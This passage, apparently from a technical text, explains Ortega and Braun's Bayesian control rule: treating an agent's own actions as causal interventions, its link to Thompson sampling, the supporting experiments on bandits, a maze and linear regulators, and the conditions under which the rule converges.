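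The statistician's example works the same way. Ortega and Braun factor the same joint distribution with $\theta$ last, as if the values of the series determined the parameter. An intervention on $X_2$ then leaves the factor $p(\theta\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)$ unchanged, and with the coin the odds are 27 to 1, the figure that was wrong before. The joint distribution alone therefore doesn't determine what an intervention does, and the designer also has to know how the data arise.

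For adaptive control, Ortega and Braun assume that nature draws the environment before the interaction starts, and that each action and observation may depend on the environment and on everything before it. The causal order is then

$$P(m),\;P(a_1\mid m),\;P(o_1\mid m,a_1),\;P(a_2\mid m,a_1,o_1),\;\dots$$

Treating the agent's action as an intervention seems safe for slot machines, because their odds don't depend on which lever the agent will pull. It is much harder to justify in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance.

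### The argument, premise by premise

The case for interventions rests on a mismatch between the actor in the model and the actor in the world.

1. The model's action probabilities, $P(a_t\mid m, a_{<t}, o_{<t})$, describe an actor who knew the latent variable $m$.
2. The agent chose $a_t$ without knowing $m$. It used only the history and perhaps a random number of its own.
3. Given the history, its action is therefore independent of $m$.
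4. The action's likelihood under the model, which does vary with $m$, therefore has no place in the agent's beliefs about $m$.

The algebra is short. Let $Q(a_t\mid a_{<t},o_{<t})$ be the rule by which the agent really chooses. It doesn't contain $m$. The probability of a history and an environment together is then the prior times one $Q$ factor and one observation factor per turn. The $Q$ factors cancel out of Bayes' rule, as the policy does in Bayes-optimal control:

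$$P(m\mid \text{history})=\frac{P(m)\prod_t P(o_t\mid m,a_{\leq t},o_{<t})}{\sum_{m'}P(m')\prod_t P(o_t\mid m',a_{\leq t},o_{<t})}.$$

Treating every past action as an intervention gives exactly this posterior. The actions appear in it only to the right of the conditioning bar, where they determine how the agent should interpret each observation.

An agent built from operation modes acts by drawing a mode from its own beliefs and following that mode's policy. This is consistent with the premise of ignorance because the agent uses its own random numbers, and nature drew the environment separately. If the agent draws mode 1 and pulls left, its action shows which mode it drew but is no evidence about which machine it faces. The naive mixture agent confuses the two draws and treats its own action as evidence about the machine.

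Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, reaches the same conclusion through game theory. In a game with hidden moves, a player must use the same rule in all situations that look the same to them. Von Neumann called a group of such situations an "information set". Ortega treats the unknown part of the environment as a hidden move by the world, and an action as a single choice that applies to every situation in the set. "Open box 1" applies equally whether the prize is in box 1 or box 2, so choosing it gives no evidence about where the prize is.

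The premise most likely to fail in practice is that the agent chose its action using only the recorded history. Suppose a robot has a reflex that pulls its arm away from heat, but the temperature reading never reaches the memory it uses to update its beliefs. When the arm jerks back, the movement is good evidence of heat, and the robot loses that evidence if it treats the movement as an intervention. The argument for ignoring an action as evidence applies when the history contains everything relevant that influenced the action, which isn't true of everything an agent's body does.

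### Control theory without interventions

Ortega and Braun raise the objection that nearly every adaptive control method conditions on actions without accounting for causality, yet these methods work. They reply that a decision maker who settles on a policy $\pi^*$ gives that policy probability one. Conditioning on an event of probability one changes nothing, so conditioning and intervening on the policy give the same distribution over outcomes.

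Ortega and colleagues give a simpler version of the reply. In control theory and reinforcement learning, the agent stands outside the probabilistic model, and its actions are indices, not random variables. For each slot machine, the designer writes down one payout distribution for the left lever and another for the right, but no probability that the agent pulls the left one. Practitioners who say they condition on an action are selecting one distribution from a family. Because the action has no likelihood, they have no likelihood term to drop, and they reach the correct posterior without noticing the issue.

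This answers the objection, but the ordinary approach still gives the right beliefs about the environment, and a designer who keeps policies out of the model doesn't need the notion of intervention. Ortega and Braun need it because they treat actions as random variables whose probabilities depend on $m$. They do this because their objective measures, in bits, how far the agent's actions deviate from a specialist's. Anyone who builds a model from records of an expert's behaviour, including the makers of language models, also needs the notion of intervention, even if they never chose to model actions this way.

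### A wrong model of who acted

A deeper objection starts from the fact that the $Q$ factors cancel by Bayes' rule alone. If an agent has a correct model of how it chooses, it can condition on its own action like any other event and learn nothing from it. On this view, the naive agent errs by applying the specialists' choice probabilities to itself, and an intervention corrects that wrong self-model.

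An example Ortega gives in support of interventions fits this reading well. Urn A contains one white ball and three black ones, and urn B contains three white and one black. A starts on the left and B on the right, then someone secretly swaps them with probability 1/2. A player then picks an urn, and a ball is drawn from it. The rules tell the player to pick the left urn with probability 3/4 if there was no swap and 1/4 if there was. A player who didn't see whether the urns were swapped can only average these instructions and pick the left urn with probability 1/2.

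Suppose this player picks the left urn. Conditioning on that choice in the original model lowers the probability of a swap from 1/2 to 1/4. As Ortega observes, the player would have to conclude that the choice had "created evidence" about something that had already happened. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probability at 1/2. If a black ball then comes out, the probability falls to 1/4 with the intervention, but to 1/10 with conditioning.

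Ortega takes this to mean that conditioning is the wrong way to update after a choice. But he also works out the probabilities that the uninformed player's choices actually produce, and conditioning gives the right answer with those. "No swap, left urn" and "swap, left urn" each have probability 1/4, so picking the left urn leaves the probability of a swap at 1/2, and drawing a black ball then lowers it to 1/4. The intervention gives the same figures. Bayes' rule gave the wrong answer only when the player used the choice probabilities of somebody who had seen the swap.

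So the self-model reading seems right, and it undercuts some of Ortega and Braun's stronger statements. They write that inference from one's own actions is "logically inconsistent", and that their work is further evidence against handling actions with the probability calculus alone. But in the urn example such inference is consistent, and with the right model it leaves the player's initial belief unchanged.

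The practical advice still holds, though, and the notation is worth keeping. An agent made of operation modes needs the specialists' action probabilities to choose its next action, so it can't overwrite them with a description of its own behavior. It could keep two models, one of how specialists act and one of how it has acted, and revise the second whenever its beliefs change its policy. An intervention lets it use a single causal model for both purposes. The agent then applies the specialists' probabilities to its next action and a point mass to each past action. Ortega describes the operation as "an accounting device for hiding information" from the player who has to choose.

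The self-model reading also helps explain how an agent should decide whether to treat an event as an action or an observation. Ortega leaves this question open, asking whether the criterion is arbitrary and whether the agent has to learn it. If the purpose of an intervention is to correct the agent's model of its own choices, the criterion is whether the agent's recorded history and its own random numbers account for the event. They account for a robot's motor command but may not account for the movement that follows, because the arm can slip or hit something. The robot should therefore intervene on the command and condition on the movement. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in neuroscience, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of its commands. Researchers have proposed that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

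### Pearl's operator and Dawid's regimes

The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a causal model as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it and fixes its value. In the box example, this removes the arrow from the prize's location to the opened box, so the choice of box carries no information about the location. Pearl's rules for working with $do$, known as the do-calculus, determine when the effect of an intervention can be computed from observational probabilities. Ortega and Braun's 2009 paper uses one of these rules, under which the source's reply has the same distribution given $\theta$ whether someone set $x_2$ or observed it.

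The statistician Philip Dawid handles the same cases without an operator. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) adds a variable $F_T$ that indicates which regime is in force. If $F_T=1$, someone imposes the treatment, and if $F_T=0$, someone withholds it. In the "idle" regime, $F_T=\varnothing$, the treatment arises as it normally does. Each regime has its own ordinary joint distribution, but $F_T$ has no probability distribution. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), which applies this approach to sequences of decisions, gives such an indicator "the logical status of a parameter, rather than a random variable".

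In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert chooses the box in the idle regime. The prize's location has the same distribution in every regime, and so does a box's content given the location and the choice. But the distribution of the content given only the choice depends on the regime. Box 1 contains the prize with probability 1 if the expert opened it and with probability 1/2 if the agent picked it blindly. The self-delusion is the agent's error of using the first probability when it picked the box blindly.

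Dawid shows where the evidence comes from by separating the intended treatment from the applied treatment. In his example, people may take aspirin mainly for evening headaches, which tend to last longer than morning ones. Being selected for aspirin then suggests a long headache, whichever treatment the person receives. Similarly, the expert's intention to open box 1 reveals where the prize is. If an agent opens box 1 at random, the expert would still have intended to open the right box, but the agent doesn't know which one that was.

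Observational data can be used to estimate the effect of an intervention if, given the treatment applied, the intended treatment provides no further information about the outcome. Dawid calls this condition ignorability. He notes that observational data can't test it, because in such data the intended and applied treatments always coincide. The most convincing reason to assume it is that a randomizing device assigned the treatments. An agent that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on its history, is in effect running a randomized trial on its environment, although the probabilities change from turn to turn.

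The two approaches give the same answer in the examples here, but Dawid's requires the designer to state what stays the same between regimes. Pearl's surgery on the graph assumes that the intervention leaves every other factor unchanged. Dawid writes this assumption as a set of independence conditions, each of which needs its own justification, and he reads no further causal meaning into the arrows. He notes that Pearl pioneered explicit intervention variables in 1993 but later largely abandoned them. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) finds that two of Dawid's proofs need an extra condition on which combinations of interventions are possible. His conclusions still hold when the choice to intervene on one variable doesn't restrict the choices for another, but an earlier treatment can limit the options for a later one.

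Regime indicators also resolve a difficulty in Ortega's urn example. He considers giving the informed and uninformed players separate choice probabilities, but rejects this because the two sets would generally violate the law of total probability. He also rejects adding a variable, KnowsSwap, that records whether the player saw the swap. The player might not know its value either, which would require a KnowsKnowsSwap, and so on without end. Both problems arise from putting the two players into a single probability distribution. If KnowsSwap is a regime indicator, it needs no probability, and each regime satisfies the law of total probability separately. The designer of an artificial agent normally knows which inputs the agent receives, and so can tell which regime applies.

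Dawid's approach conflicts with Ortega and Braun's on whether an action has a probability distribution before it is taken. For Dawid, a decision that is still open to the person making it has no distribution, and only its effects are random. Ortega and Braun's agent has to assign a probability to its next action, because it draws that action at random and the objective scores it in bits. Once the agent has acted, the difference disappears, because a point mass on a past action has the same effect as a regime indicator, which is an index that selects a distribution for the next observation.

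## The Bayesian control rule and how it runs

The naive mixture agent minimizes its average loss over histories that the specialists would have produced. Ortega and Braun correct this by keeping the same measure of loss but changing the average, so that the specialists' action probabilities no longer affect how much weight a history gets. The target for the agent's next action still comes from the specialists.

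### The corrected objective

Let $h$ stand for the history before turn $t$. As before, the loss on the next action is the relative entropy between the action probabilities of specialist $m$ and those of the agent $R$. The corrected sum over histories is

$$A_m^{do}(t)=\sum_{h} P(o_{<t}\mid m, do(a_{<t}))\; D\bigl(P(a_t\mid m,h)\,\|\,R(a_t\mid h)\bigr).$$

The weight on each history now comes from the observations alone:

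$$P(o_{<t}\mid m, do(a_{<t}))=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}P(o_k\mid m,a_{\leq k},o_{<k}).$$

In the original objective, the weight also included specialist $m$'s probability for every past action. The interventions replace each of those probabilities with one. Ortega and Braun treat the loss on observations, $O_m^{do}(t)$, in the same way, with the action just issued as one more intervention. The total to minimize is

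$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_m P(m)\,\bigl[A_m^{do}(t)+O_m^{do}(t)\bigr].$$

The change matters most for histories that a specialist would never produce, such as a pull of the right lever when the specialist always pulls left. The corrected objective gives weight to these histories, which had none in the original, and it penalizes an agent that stays on the right lever after a string of losses there.

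Taken literally, the formula for $A_m^{do}(t)$ isn't an average, because its weights don't sum to one. Ten pulls of a two-lever machine allow 1,024 sequences of actions, and the weights sum to one for each sequence, so their total is 1,024. Ortega and Braun therefore describe a set of objectives, one for each fixed sequence of actions, and their proof shows that the same agent minimizes all of them.

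### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper identifies the minimizing agent. The proof repeats the argument for prediction with the interventions in place, starting with the action loss on a single turn. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms, and the one without $R$ contributes a constant $c$. This leaves

$$c-\sum_m P(m)\sum_h P(o_{<t}\mid m,do(a_{<t}))\sum_{a_t}P(a_t\mid m,h)\log_2 R(a_t\mid h).$$

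Bayes' rule rewrites the product of prior and weight as

$$P(m)\,P(o_{<t}\mid m,do(a_{<t}))=P(m\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})\;P(o_{<t}\mid do(a_{<t})).$$

The second factor on the right doesn't depend on $m$, so the sum over modes can move inside:

$$c-\sum_h P(o_{<t}\mid do(a_{<t}))\sum_{a_t}\bar P(a_t\mid h)\log_2 R(a_t\mid h),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \bar P(a_t\mid h)=\sum_m P(m\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})\,P(a_t\mid m,h).$$

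For each history, the inner sum with its minus sign is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $R(a_t\mid h)=\bar P(a_t\mid h)$. The factor in front determines how much the history counts in the total, but any positive factor gives the same best $R$ for that history, so the oversized sum doesn't affect the solution. The same steps work for the observations and for every other turn, and the solution for one turn doesn't restrict the others.

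The posterior in $\bar P$ is proportional to the prior times the likelihoods of the observations, as derived earlier for an agent that doesn't know $m$. The solution is unique for every history whose observations have positive probability under at least one mode.

Ortega and Braun remark that a designer could have reached this solution without any objective, by applying probability theory and the rules for interventions directly to the mixture. The theorem therefore leads to the same agent and shows a sense in which it is optimal.

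### The rule as a procedure

The solution for actions is the *Bayesian control rule*. After $t$ turns, the agent issues its next action with probability

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_{\leq t}),o_{\leq t})=\sum_m P(a_{t+1}\mid m,a_{\leq t},o_{\leq t})\;P(m\mid do(a_{\leq t}),o_{\leq t}),$$

and it updates the weights of the modes one observation at a time:

$$P(m\mid do(a_{\leq t}),o_{\leq t})=\frac{P(o_t\mid m,a_{\leq t},o_{<t})\;P(m\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})}{\sum_{m'}P(o_t\mid m',a_{\leq t},o_{<t})\;P(m'\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})}.$$

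The agent doesn't have to evaluate the sum over modes in order to act. On each turn it goes through four steps:

1. Draw an operation mode at random according to the current weights.
2. Draw an action from that mode's policy and issue it, leaving the weights as they are.
3. Receive an observation.
4. Multiply each mode's weight by the probability that the mode gave to the observation, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

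The agent then discards the mode it drew and draws a new one on the next turn. The computation runs forward in time, without searching a tree of possible futures. If the set of modes is finite, each update takes one multiplication per mode. The difficult part is working out the specialists' policies, which the designer has to supply.

The theorem also gives the agent's probability for the next observation, which is the average of the modes' probabilities with the same weights, whichever action the agent has just issued.

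### One pull, two agents

A two-lever example allows a numerical comparison of the agents. One lever pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the agents don't know which is which. Lever 1 is better in mode 1, and lever 2 is better in mode 2. Each mode's policy pulls its better lever with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Both modes start with weight 1/2, so each agent pulls lever 1 with probability 1/2 on the first turn. Suppose both agents pull lever 1 and it pays nothing.

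Under the control rule, the weight of mode 1 becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.25}{0.5\times0.25+0.5\times0.75}=0.25.$$

The naive agent also multiplies by the probability that each mode's policy gave to the pull:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9\times0.25}{0.5\times0.9\times0.25+0.5\times0.1\times0.75}=0.75.$$

| | Control rule | Naive mixture agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in mode 1 at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
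| After pulling lever 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| After lever 1 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance of pulling lever 1 again | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last row averages the two policies with the new weights. For the control rule, this gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The naive agent becomes more likely to pull lever 1 again after it fails. If it does, the second pull raises its belief in mode 1 to 27/28, and it assigns probability 0.73 to a payout. The correct probability given the evidence is 0.375, as the control rule predicts.

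When the naive agent pulls lever 1, it multiplies its odds on mode 1 by nine, and a loss then divides them by only three. Each failed pull therefore triples its odds that the lever is good. After three failures in a row, the naive agent gives mode 1 a probability of 0.96, while an agent using the control rule would give it 0.04.

The policies in this example never rule an action out, so the naive agent can't become completely certain after a single pull, as it did with rigid specialists, but it can still get stuck. Suppose lever 2 is better and the naive agent is nearly sure of mode 1. It pulls lever 1 about nine times in ten, and its odds on the wrong mode grow by an average factor of about 3.3 per turn (a geometric mean over the two levers). Under the control rule, those odds shrink by a factor of about 1.7 per turn, whichever lever the agent pulls.

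Each agent is nevertheless the best one by its own objective. After the failed pull, the corrected objective weights the two specialists 0.25 and 0.75, so the expected loss on the next action is 0.41 bits for the control rule and 0.90 bits for the naive agent. The original objective reverses the weights, which swaps the two losses. Its weights suit an observer watching a specialist, but this agent chose lever 1 itself by a coin toss.

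On the second pull, counting the evidence twice helps the naive agent when the evidence happens to agree with its action. If lever 1 pays the first time, the naive agent repeats it with probability 0.87 and the control rule with probability 0.70, so their chances of a second payout are 0.59 and 0.55. If lever 1 fails, the naive agent's chance of a payout is 0.45, which is worse than choosing by coin toss, and the control rule's is 0.55.

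An agent using the control rule also reproduces the specialists' faults. Even after it has identified the better lever, it still pulls the worse one a tenth of the time, because the right specialist does.

### Thompson's proposal of 1933

*Thompson sampling* means drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true. It is named after William R. Thompson, who studied how to use limited data when a decision must be made before more can be collected. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) considered how to compare two medical treatments while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested that if the evidence so far gives probability $P$ that treatment 1 is better, a share $P$ of the next patients should receive it and a share $1-P$ should receive the other.

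Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, explains this choice by considering a general rule in which the share of treatment 1 is an increasing function $f(P)$. The alternative to such a rule that he had in mind was to use both treatments equally up to some point and then drop one. Under the general rule, the probability that treatment 1 is worse and a patient receives it is $(1-P)f(P)$, and the corresponding probability for treatment 2 is $P(1-f(P))$. Thompson chose $f(P)=P$ because only this choice makes the two probabilities equal.

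Suppose that one patient has taken drug 1 and recovered, and nobody has taken drug 2. If every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability $P$ that drug 1 is better is now 2/3. Thompson's rule then gives drug 2 to a third of the next patients. This makes the risk of wrongly giving drug 1 equal to the risk of wrongly giving drug 2, and the total chance that the next patient gets the worse drug is $2P(1-P)$, or 4/9. Giving everyone drug 1 would reduce that chance to 1/3, but the experimenter would learn nothing about drug 2 and might abandon the better drug because of one lucky recovery. Equalizing the two risks therefore doesn't minimize the next patient's total risk, but it allows the comparison to continue.

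The control rule reproduces Thompson's shares when each mode's policy takes the best action under its hypothesis. An action's probability is then the total weight of the modes in which it is best, so with two treatments, drug 1 has probability $P$. The agent can choose a drug without calculating $P$ by drawing a success rate for each drug from the posterior and giving the one with the higher draw. Drug 1 has the higher draw with probability exactly $P$.

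Ortega and Braun relate this to "probability matching", which psychologists have observed in people and animals. Someone who knows that a light comes on 70% of the time, and predicts "on" in 70% of the trials, is right only 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they always predicted "on". Thompson sampling instead chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. That probability changes with the evidence, so the agent randomizes less as it learns.

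### What the derivation adds

The 2010 paper neither uses the name "Thompson sampling" nor cites Thompson. Ortega's web tutorial, *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, says that as far as he knew, the method only got that name from a 2011 paper by Chapelle and Li. The 2010 paper does cite a 1997 thesis by Jeremy Wyatt, who proposed choosing a lever according to how likely it is to be the best. By 2013, Ortega and Braun were calling their rule "generalized Thompson sampling".

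The Bayesian control rule generalizes Thompson sampling. In Thompson's problem, an experimenter repeatedly chooses between two treatments with fixed success rates. In the control rule, a mode's hypothesis and policy can both depend on the whole history, and the policy doesn't have to maximize a reward. Ortega's tutorial suggests building modes from recordings of real robots, trajectories that the designer wants a system to follow, or equilibrium strategies in games.

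The derivation also determines how to handle the probabilities of past actions. Thompson didn't face this question because his model assigned no probabilities to the doctor's choices.

The optimality claim is more limited, because the theorem measures loss in bits, not utility. It gives a designer who doesn't care about bits no reason to prefer Thompson sampling to other ways of exploring.

In 2013, Ortega and Braun offered a further argument by comparing control with statistical estimation, where a model can overfit a small sample by matching it too closely or underfit it by being too vague. They argue that an agent acting on its best guess about the right policy overfits its experience in the same way. An agent that draws policies from the posterior randomizes exactly as much as its uncertainty warrants, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

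This explains why an agent's randomness should decrease as evidence comes in, but it doesn't account for how long the agent has left to use what it learns. In the earlier example, one lever pays with probability 0.6 and the other pays either always or never. An agent following the control rule tries the second lever with probability 1/2 on the first pull, whether it has one pull left or ten.

### Ten levers

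In 2010, Ortega and Braun tested the rule on slot machines and a maze and, in a companion paper, on linear control problems. The experiments compare Thompson sampling with other ways of exploring. They give no direct evidence about interventions, because none of the rival methods was the naive mixture agent.

For the slot machines, Ortega and Braun gave each run ten levers, with payout probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every possible list of ten payout probabilities is an operation mode, whose policy pulls the lever with the highest number on the list. There are infinitely many such lists, so the sum over modes becomes an integral. The agent never has to compute it, because the posterior has a simple form. With a uniform prior, a lever that has paid $r$ times and failed $f$ times has the posterior density

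$$p(\theta\mid r,f)\;\propto\;\theta^{\,r}(1-\theta)^{f},$$

which statisticians call a Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $f+1$. The whole memory of the agent is two counters per lever. On each turn it draws one number from each lever's distribution, pulls the lever with the highest draw, and adds one to the appropriate counter.

Draws for a lever with a short record vary widely. For example, if a lever has one win and one loss, about a tenth of its draws exceed 0.8, so the agent may still choose it over a lever known to win about 80% of the time. After fifty wins and fifty losses, almost none of its draws exceed 0.8. The agent therefore gradually stops trying bad levers without needing a schedule.

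One comparison agent used Gittins indices, which Ortega and Braun computed with a discount factor of 0.999 per turn and a horizon of 1,300 turns. The other was an epsilon-greedy agent, which usually pulls the lever with the best average so far and occasionally pulls one at random. Each agent played 1,000 runs of 1,000 turns.

The epsilon-greedy agent improved quickly and then stalled, pulling the best lever only about 60% of the time. The control rule and the Gittins agent ended with essentially the same performance, but the Gittins agent did significantly better early in the runs. The control rule needed no precomputation, whereas the Gittins indices took several hours to compute beforehand, and the computation required grows as the square of the horizon.

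The win over epsilon-greedy is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. Epsilon-greedy's probability of a random pull started at 0.1 and must have been meant to shrink by 1% each turn. The printed exponent has a minus sign, which would make the probability exceed one by about turn 230. With the intended 1% decrease, the agent makes about ten random pulls in a thousand turns, or one per lever. An agent that explores so little will often settle on a lever that gave good rewards early by chance. Ortega and Braun chose these settings after several test runs to maximize average performance in the last trials, but they don't report how thorough the search was.

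The comparison with Gittins indices is more informative because they are a strong benchmark. But the experimenters drew the payout probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the control rule assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the rule works with a mistaken prior. In a later simulation from Ortega's tutorial, Thompson sampling came very close to the Gittins solution and did significantly better than UCB1, a method that adds a bonus to the average payouts of rarely pulled levers.

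### A maze with one-way membranes

In a maze, an action also changes where the agent is, so the best move depends on what comes after it. Ortega and Braun used a 7×7 grid with a goal, adapted from work by Sridhar Mahadevan. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It reaches the intended square with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands on a random free neighbouring square. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2.5 and moves the agent to a random square.

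The grid also contains one-way membranes, arranged in upside-down cups that the agent can enter from any side but leave only through the bottom. Crossing a membrane gives a reward of 1, so an agent can settle into a loop of entering and leaving a cup and never discover that it could get more reward at the goal.

A straightforward use of the control rule would draw a complete map of the maze from the posterior on every turn, solve it, make one move and throw the solution away. Ortega and Braun avoid this cost by defining the modes through solutions instead of maps. Each mode is a table of numbers $Q(x,a)$, the relative value of taking action $a$ in square $x$ and acting optimally from then on, together with an average reward per step, $\rho$. For an optimal table, these numbers satisfy

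$$Q(x,a)+\rho=r(x,a)+\mathbf{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q(x',a')\Bigr],$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the immediate reward and $x'$ is the next square. Rearranging the equation turns each table into a prediction of the reward for a move that the agent has just made:

$$r(x,a)\approx Q(x,a)+\rho-\max_{a'}Q(x',a').$$

Ortega and Braun treat the remaining error as normally distributed noise. Tables that predict the received rewards well gain weight. Each table's policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ in the current square.

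The agent draws a table from the posterior by Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that redraws one value at a time while holding the others fixed. It makes one pass through the table per move. When it redraws a value, it treats the maxima in the formula as constants, although they depend on the same values. The agent in the experiment therefore only approximates the control rule, which makes it harder to attribute its results to the theory.

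The comparison method was R-learning, which keeps a single table of values and a running estimate of the average reward, and corrects both after each move. To explore, it sometimes adds a bonus of $C$ divided by the number of times it has tried an action in that square. Ortega and Braun tried three values of $C$ and ran each method ten times, for half a million steps per run. The table gives the average reward at the end of the runs.

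| Method | Average reward (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.3582 ± 0.0038 |
| R-learning, $C=30$ | 0.3056 ± 0.0063 |
| R-learning, $C=200$ | 0.2314 ± 0.0024 |
| R-learning, $C=5$ | 0.2049 ± 0.0012 |

The control rule earned 17% more than the best version of R-learning. It started more slowly, and R-learning with $C=5$ or $C=30$ earned more until about step 125,000. Ortega and Braun attribute the slow start to the nearly flat initial distribution over modes, which makes the agent move almost at random.

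The gap is much larger than the variation between runs, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Tuning is a more plausible explanation. R-learning's score rose by half when $C$ went from 5 to 30 and fell again at 200, and nobody tried the values in between. All three versions used the same two learning rates. Ortega and Braun report that R-learning did find the optimal policy when it explored enough, so part of its shortfall may come from continuing to make exploratory moves rather than from a failure to learn.

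They also describe the control rule as free of parameters. That is true of the general formula, but this agent needed a prior mean, a prior precision and a noise level, all of which they set to one. Those values are sensible in a maze whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2.5, but a designer who didn't know the scale of the rewards would have had to find suitable values.

### Steering a linear system

Braun and Ortega (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Adaptive Control in Linear Quadratic Regulators*, applied the rule to a standard problem in engineering. The state $x_t$ of a system, such as the position and velocity of a hand, changes according to

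$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t+\text{noise},$$

where $u_t$ is the control signal, and the controller pays a cost that is quadratic in both $x_t$ and $u_t$. If the matrices $F$ and $G$ are known, the best control is $u_t=-Lx_t$, and a matrix equation due to Riccati gives the gains $L$. An adaptive controller has to estimate $F$ and $G$ as it goes.

The usual shortcut, "certainty equivalence", puts the current best estimates into the Riccati equation as if they were exact. The control rule instead draws values of $F$ and $G$ from the posterior, solves the equation with those values, and applies the resulting gains for one step. While the posterior is broad, the gains vary widely and the controller's movements are erratic, which produces informative data. The variation fades as the estimates improve.

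The first test was a simulated reaching movement, in which the controller had to estimate 24 numbers and bring a point mass to the centre of a plane. Braun and Ortega measured how far the gains in use were from the optimal ones over the last 3,000 steps of 100 runs. The mean absolute error was 8.26 for certainty equivalence and 2.085 for the control rule. In a second test, they drew the entries of $F$ and $G$ at random for each of 100 runs and exposed both controllers to the same random disturbances. Over the last 100 of 500 steps, the errors were 0.536 for certainty equivalence and 0.111 for the control rule.

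A four- or fivefold reduction in error is large, but the comparison is with certainty equivalence, which has a known defect. Braun and Ortega cite earlier work showing that it may never identify the system correctly, because a controller that acts on its best guess can stop producing the data that would correct the guess. Engineers had already proposed remedies, including deliberate random excitation and estimators biased towards low costs, but the experiment included none of them. The experiment supports the view that a controller should take its own uncertainty into account, but it doesn't show that sampling from the posterior is the best way to do so. Errors in the gains are also an imperfect measure of how much the cost rises, since some gains affect it more than others.

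Braun and Ortega also tested a version of the control rule that learns the value of its actions directly from noisy observations of the cost, without estimating $F$ and $G$. They compared it with policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that needs added noise to explore. On randomly generated systems, with 100 trials of 50 steps, the gain errors over the last 20 trials were 2.5 for policy iteration and 0.55 for the control rule. They attributed the advantage to the added noise, which never fades and keeps policy iteration from settling at the lowest cost.

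This version works only on well-behaved problems. The quantities it has to infer often differ by orders of magnitude, and Braun and Ortega had no solution for such cases, which include their own reaching task. They demonstrated it on a massless particle, whose position changes by the amount of the control signal. Their filter could also produce estimates that violated a mathematical constraint of the problem, so they discarded any update that did.

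## When the rule finds the right policy and when it fails

An agent that follows the control rule should end up acting like the specialist for its real environment. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, but they prove that it happens when the set of operation modes is finite and satisfies two conditions they call boundedness and consistency.

### Evidence against a mode

Let $m^*$ be the true mode and $m$ a rival. The proof tracks a running sum called the *divergence process*:

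$$d_t(m^*\|m)=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ln\frac{P(o_k\mid m^*,a_{\leq k},o_{<k})}{P(o_k\mid m,a_{\leq k},o_{<k})}.$$

Each term is the change in the log-odds between the two modes after one observation. The rival's weight is at most $\frac{P(m)}{P(m^*)}e^{-d_t}$, so it goes to zero if the sum $d_t$ grows without limit.

In the earlier problem with two slot machines, each result either multiplies or divides the odds on the true machine by three. With probability 3/4 it multiplies them, which adds $\ln 3$, about 1.10, to the sum. Otherwise it subtracts the same amount. The average gain is 0.55 per pull, so after twenty pulls the odds are typically about $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1.

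In most problems the growth rate depends on the agent's actions. For example, pulling a lever that pays equally often under both modes adds nothing to the sum. Since the agent draws a new mode on every turn, its evidence comes from a random mixture of policies. Ortega and Braun therefore group the turns by the mode the agent drew and add up the evidence for each group separately. The expected evidence on any turn is a relative entropy averaged over actions, so it is never negative. The theorem's conditions are meant to make individual runs behave like these averages.

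### Boundedness, the core and consistency

*Boundedness* requires the evidence gathered under each policy to stay within a fixed distance $C$ of its average. For any small probability $\delta$, there must be a $C$ for which this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, however long the run.

To see what can go wrong without it, suppose that the slot machine pays into a sealed box and reports each result on a screen. With probability 1/2, the screen breaks before the first result and stays blank. The evidence grows by 0.55 per pull in runs with a working screen and stays at zero in the others. The average over all runs grows by 0.27 per pull, so the gap between each run and the average keeps widening. If the screen breaks, the agent keeps pulling both levers equally often forever.

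Ortega and Braun show that if boundedness holds, the true mode's weight stays above some positive constant with probability as close to one as desired. The agent therefore keeps drawing the true mode and using that mode's policy to test the other modes.

Some rivals survive this test. Suppose lever 1 pays with probability 0.6 in both modes, while lever 2 pays with probability 0.5 in the true mode and 0.7 in the rival. The true mode's policy is to always pull lever 1, which gives no evidence against the rival. The *core* of $m^*$ is the set of modes that behave like $m^*$ under $m^*$'s own policy. A mode is outside the core if the evidence against it grows without limit whenever the agent uses that policy with at least some fixed positive probability on every turn. Some differences only show up after the agent has used one policy for many turns in a row, and the fixed minimum probability ensures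 that runs of any given length eventually occur. The second step of the proof shows that every mode outside the core loses all its weight.

*Consistency* requires the modes that remain, which are those in the core, to choose the same actions as $m^*$ in the long run. If a designer builds two modes from recordings of a skilled driver and a careless one, and gives both the same predictions about the road, no observation can separate them. Their relative weights then never change, and the agent alternates between the two styles forever. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) compares consistency to the sure-thing principle of decision theory, under which a difference that doesn't affect the outcome shouldn't affect the choice. When both conditions hold, all the remaining weight belongs to modes with the right policy, and the agent's action probabilities converge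 with probability one to those of the correct specialist.

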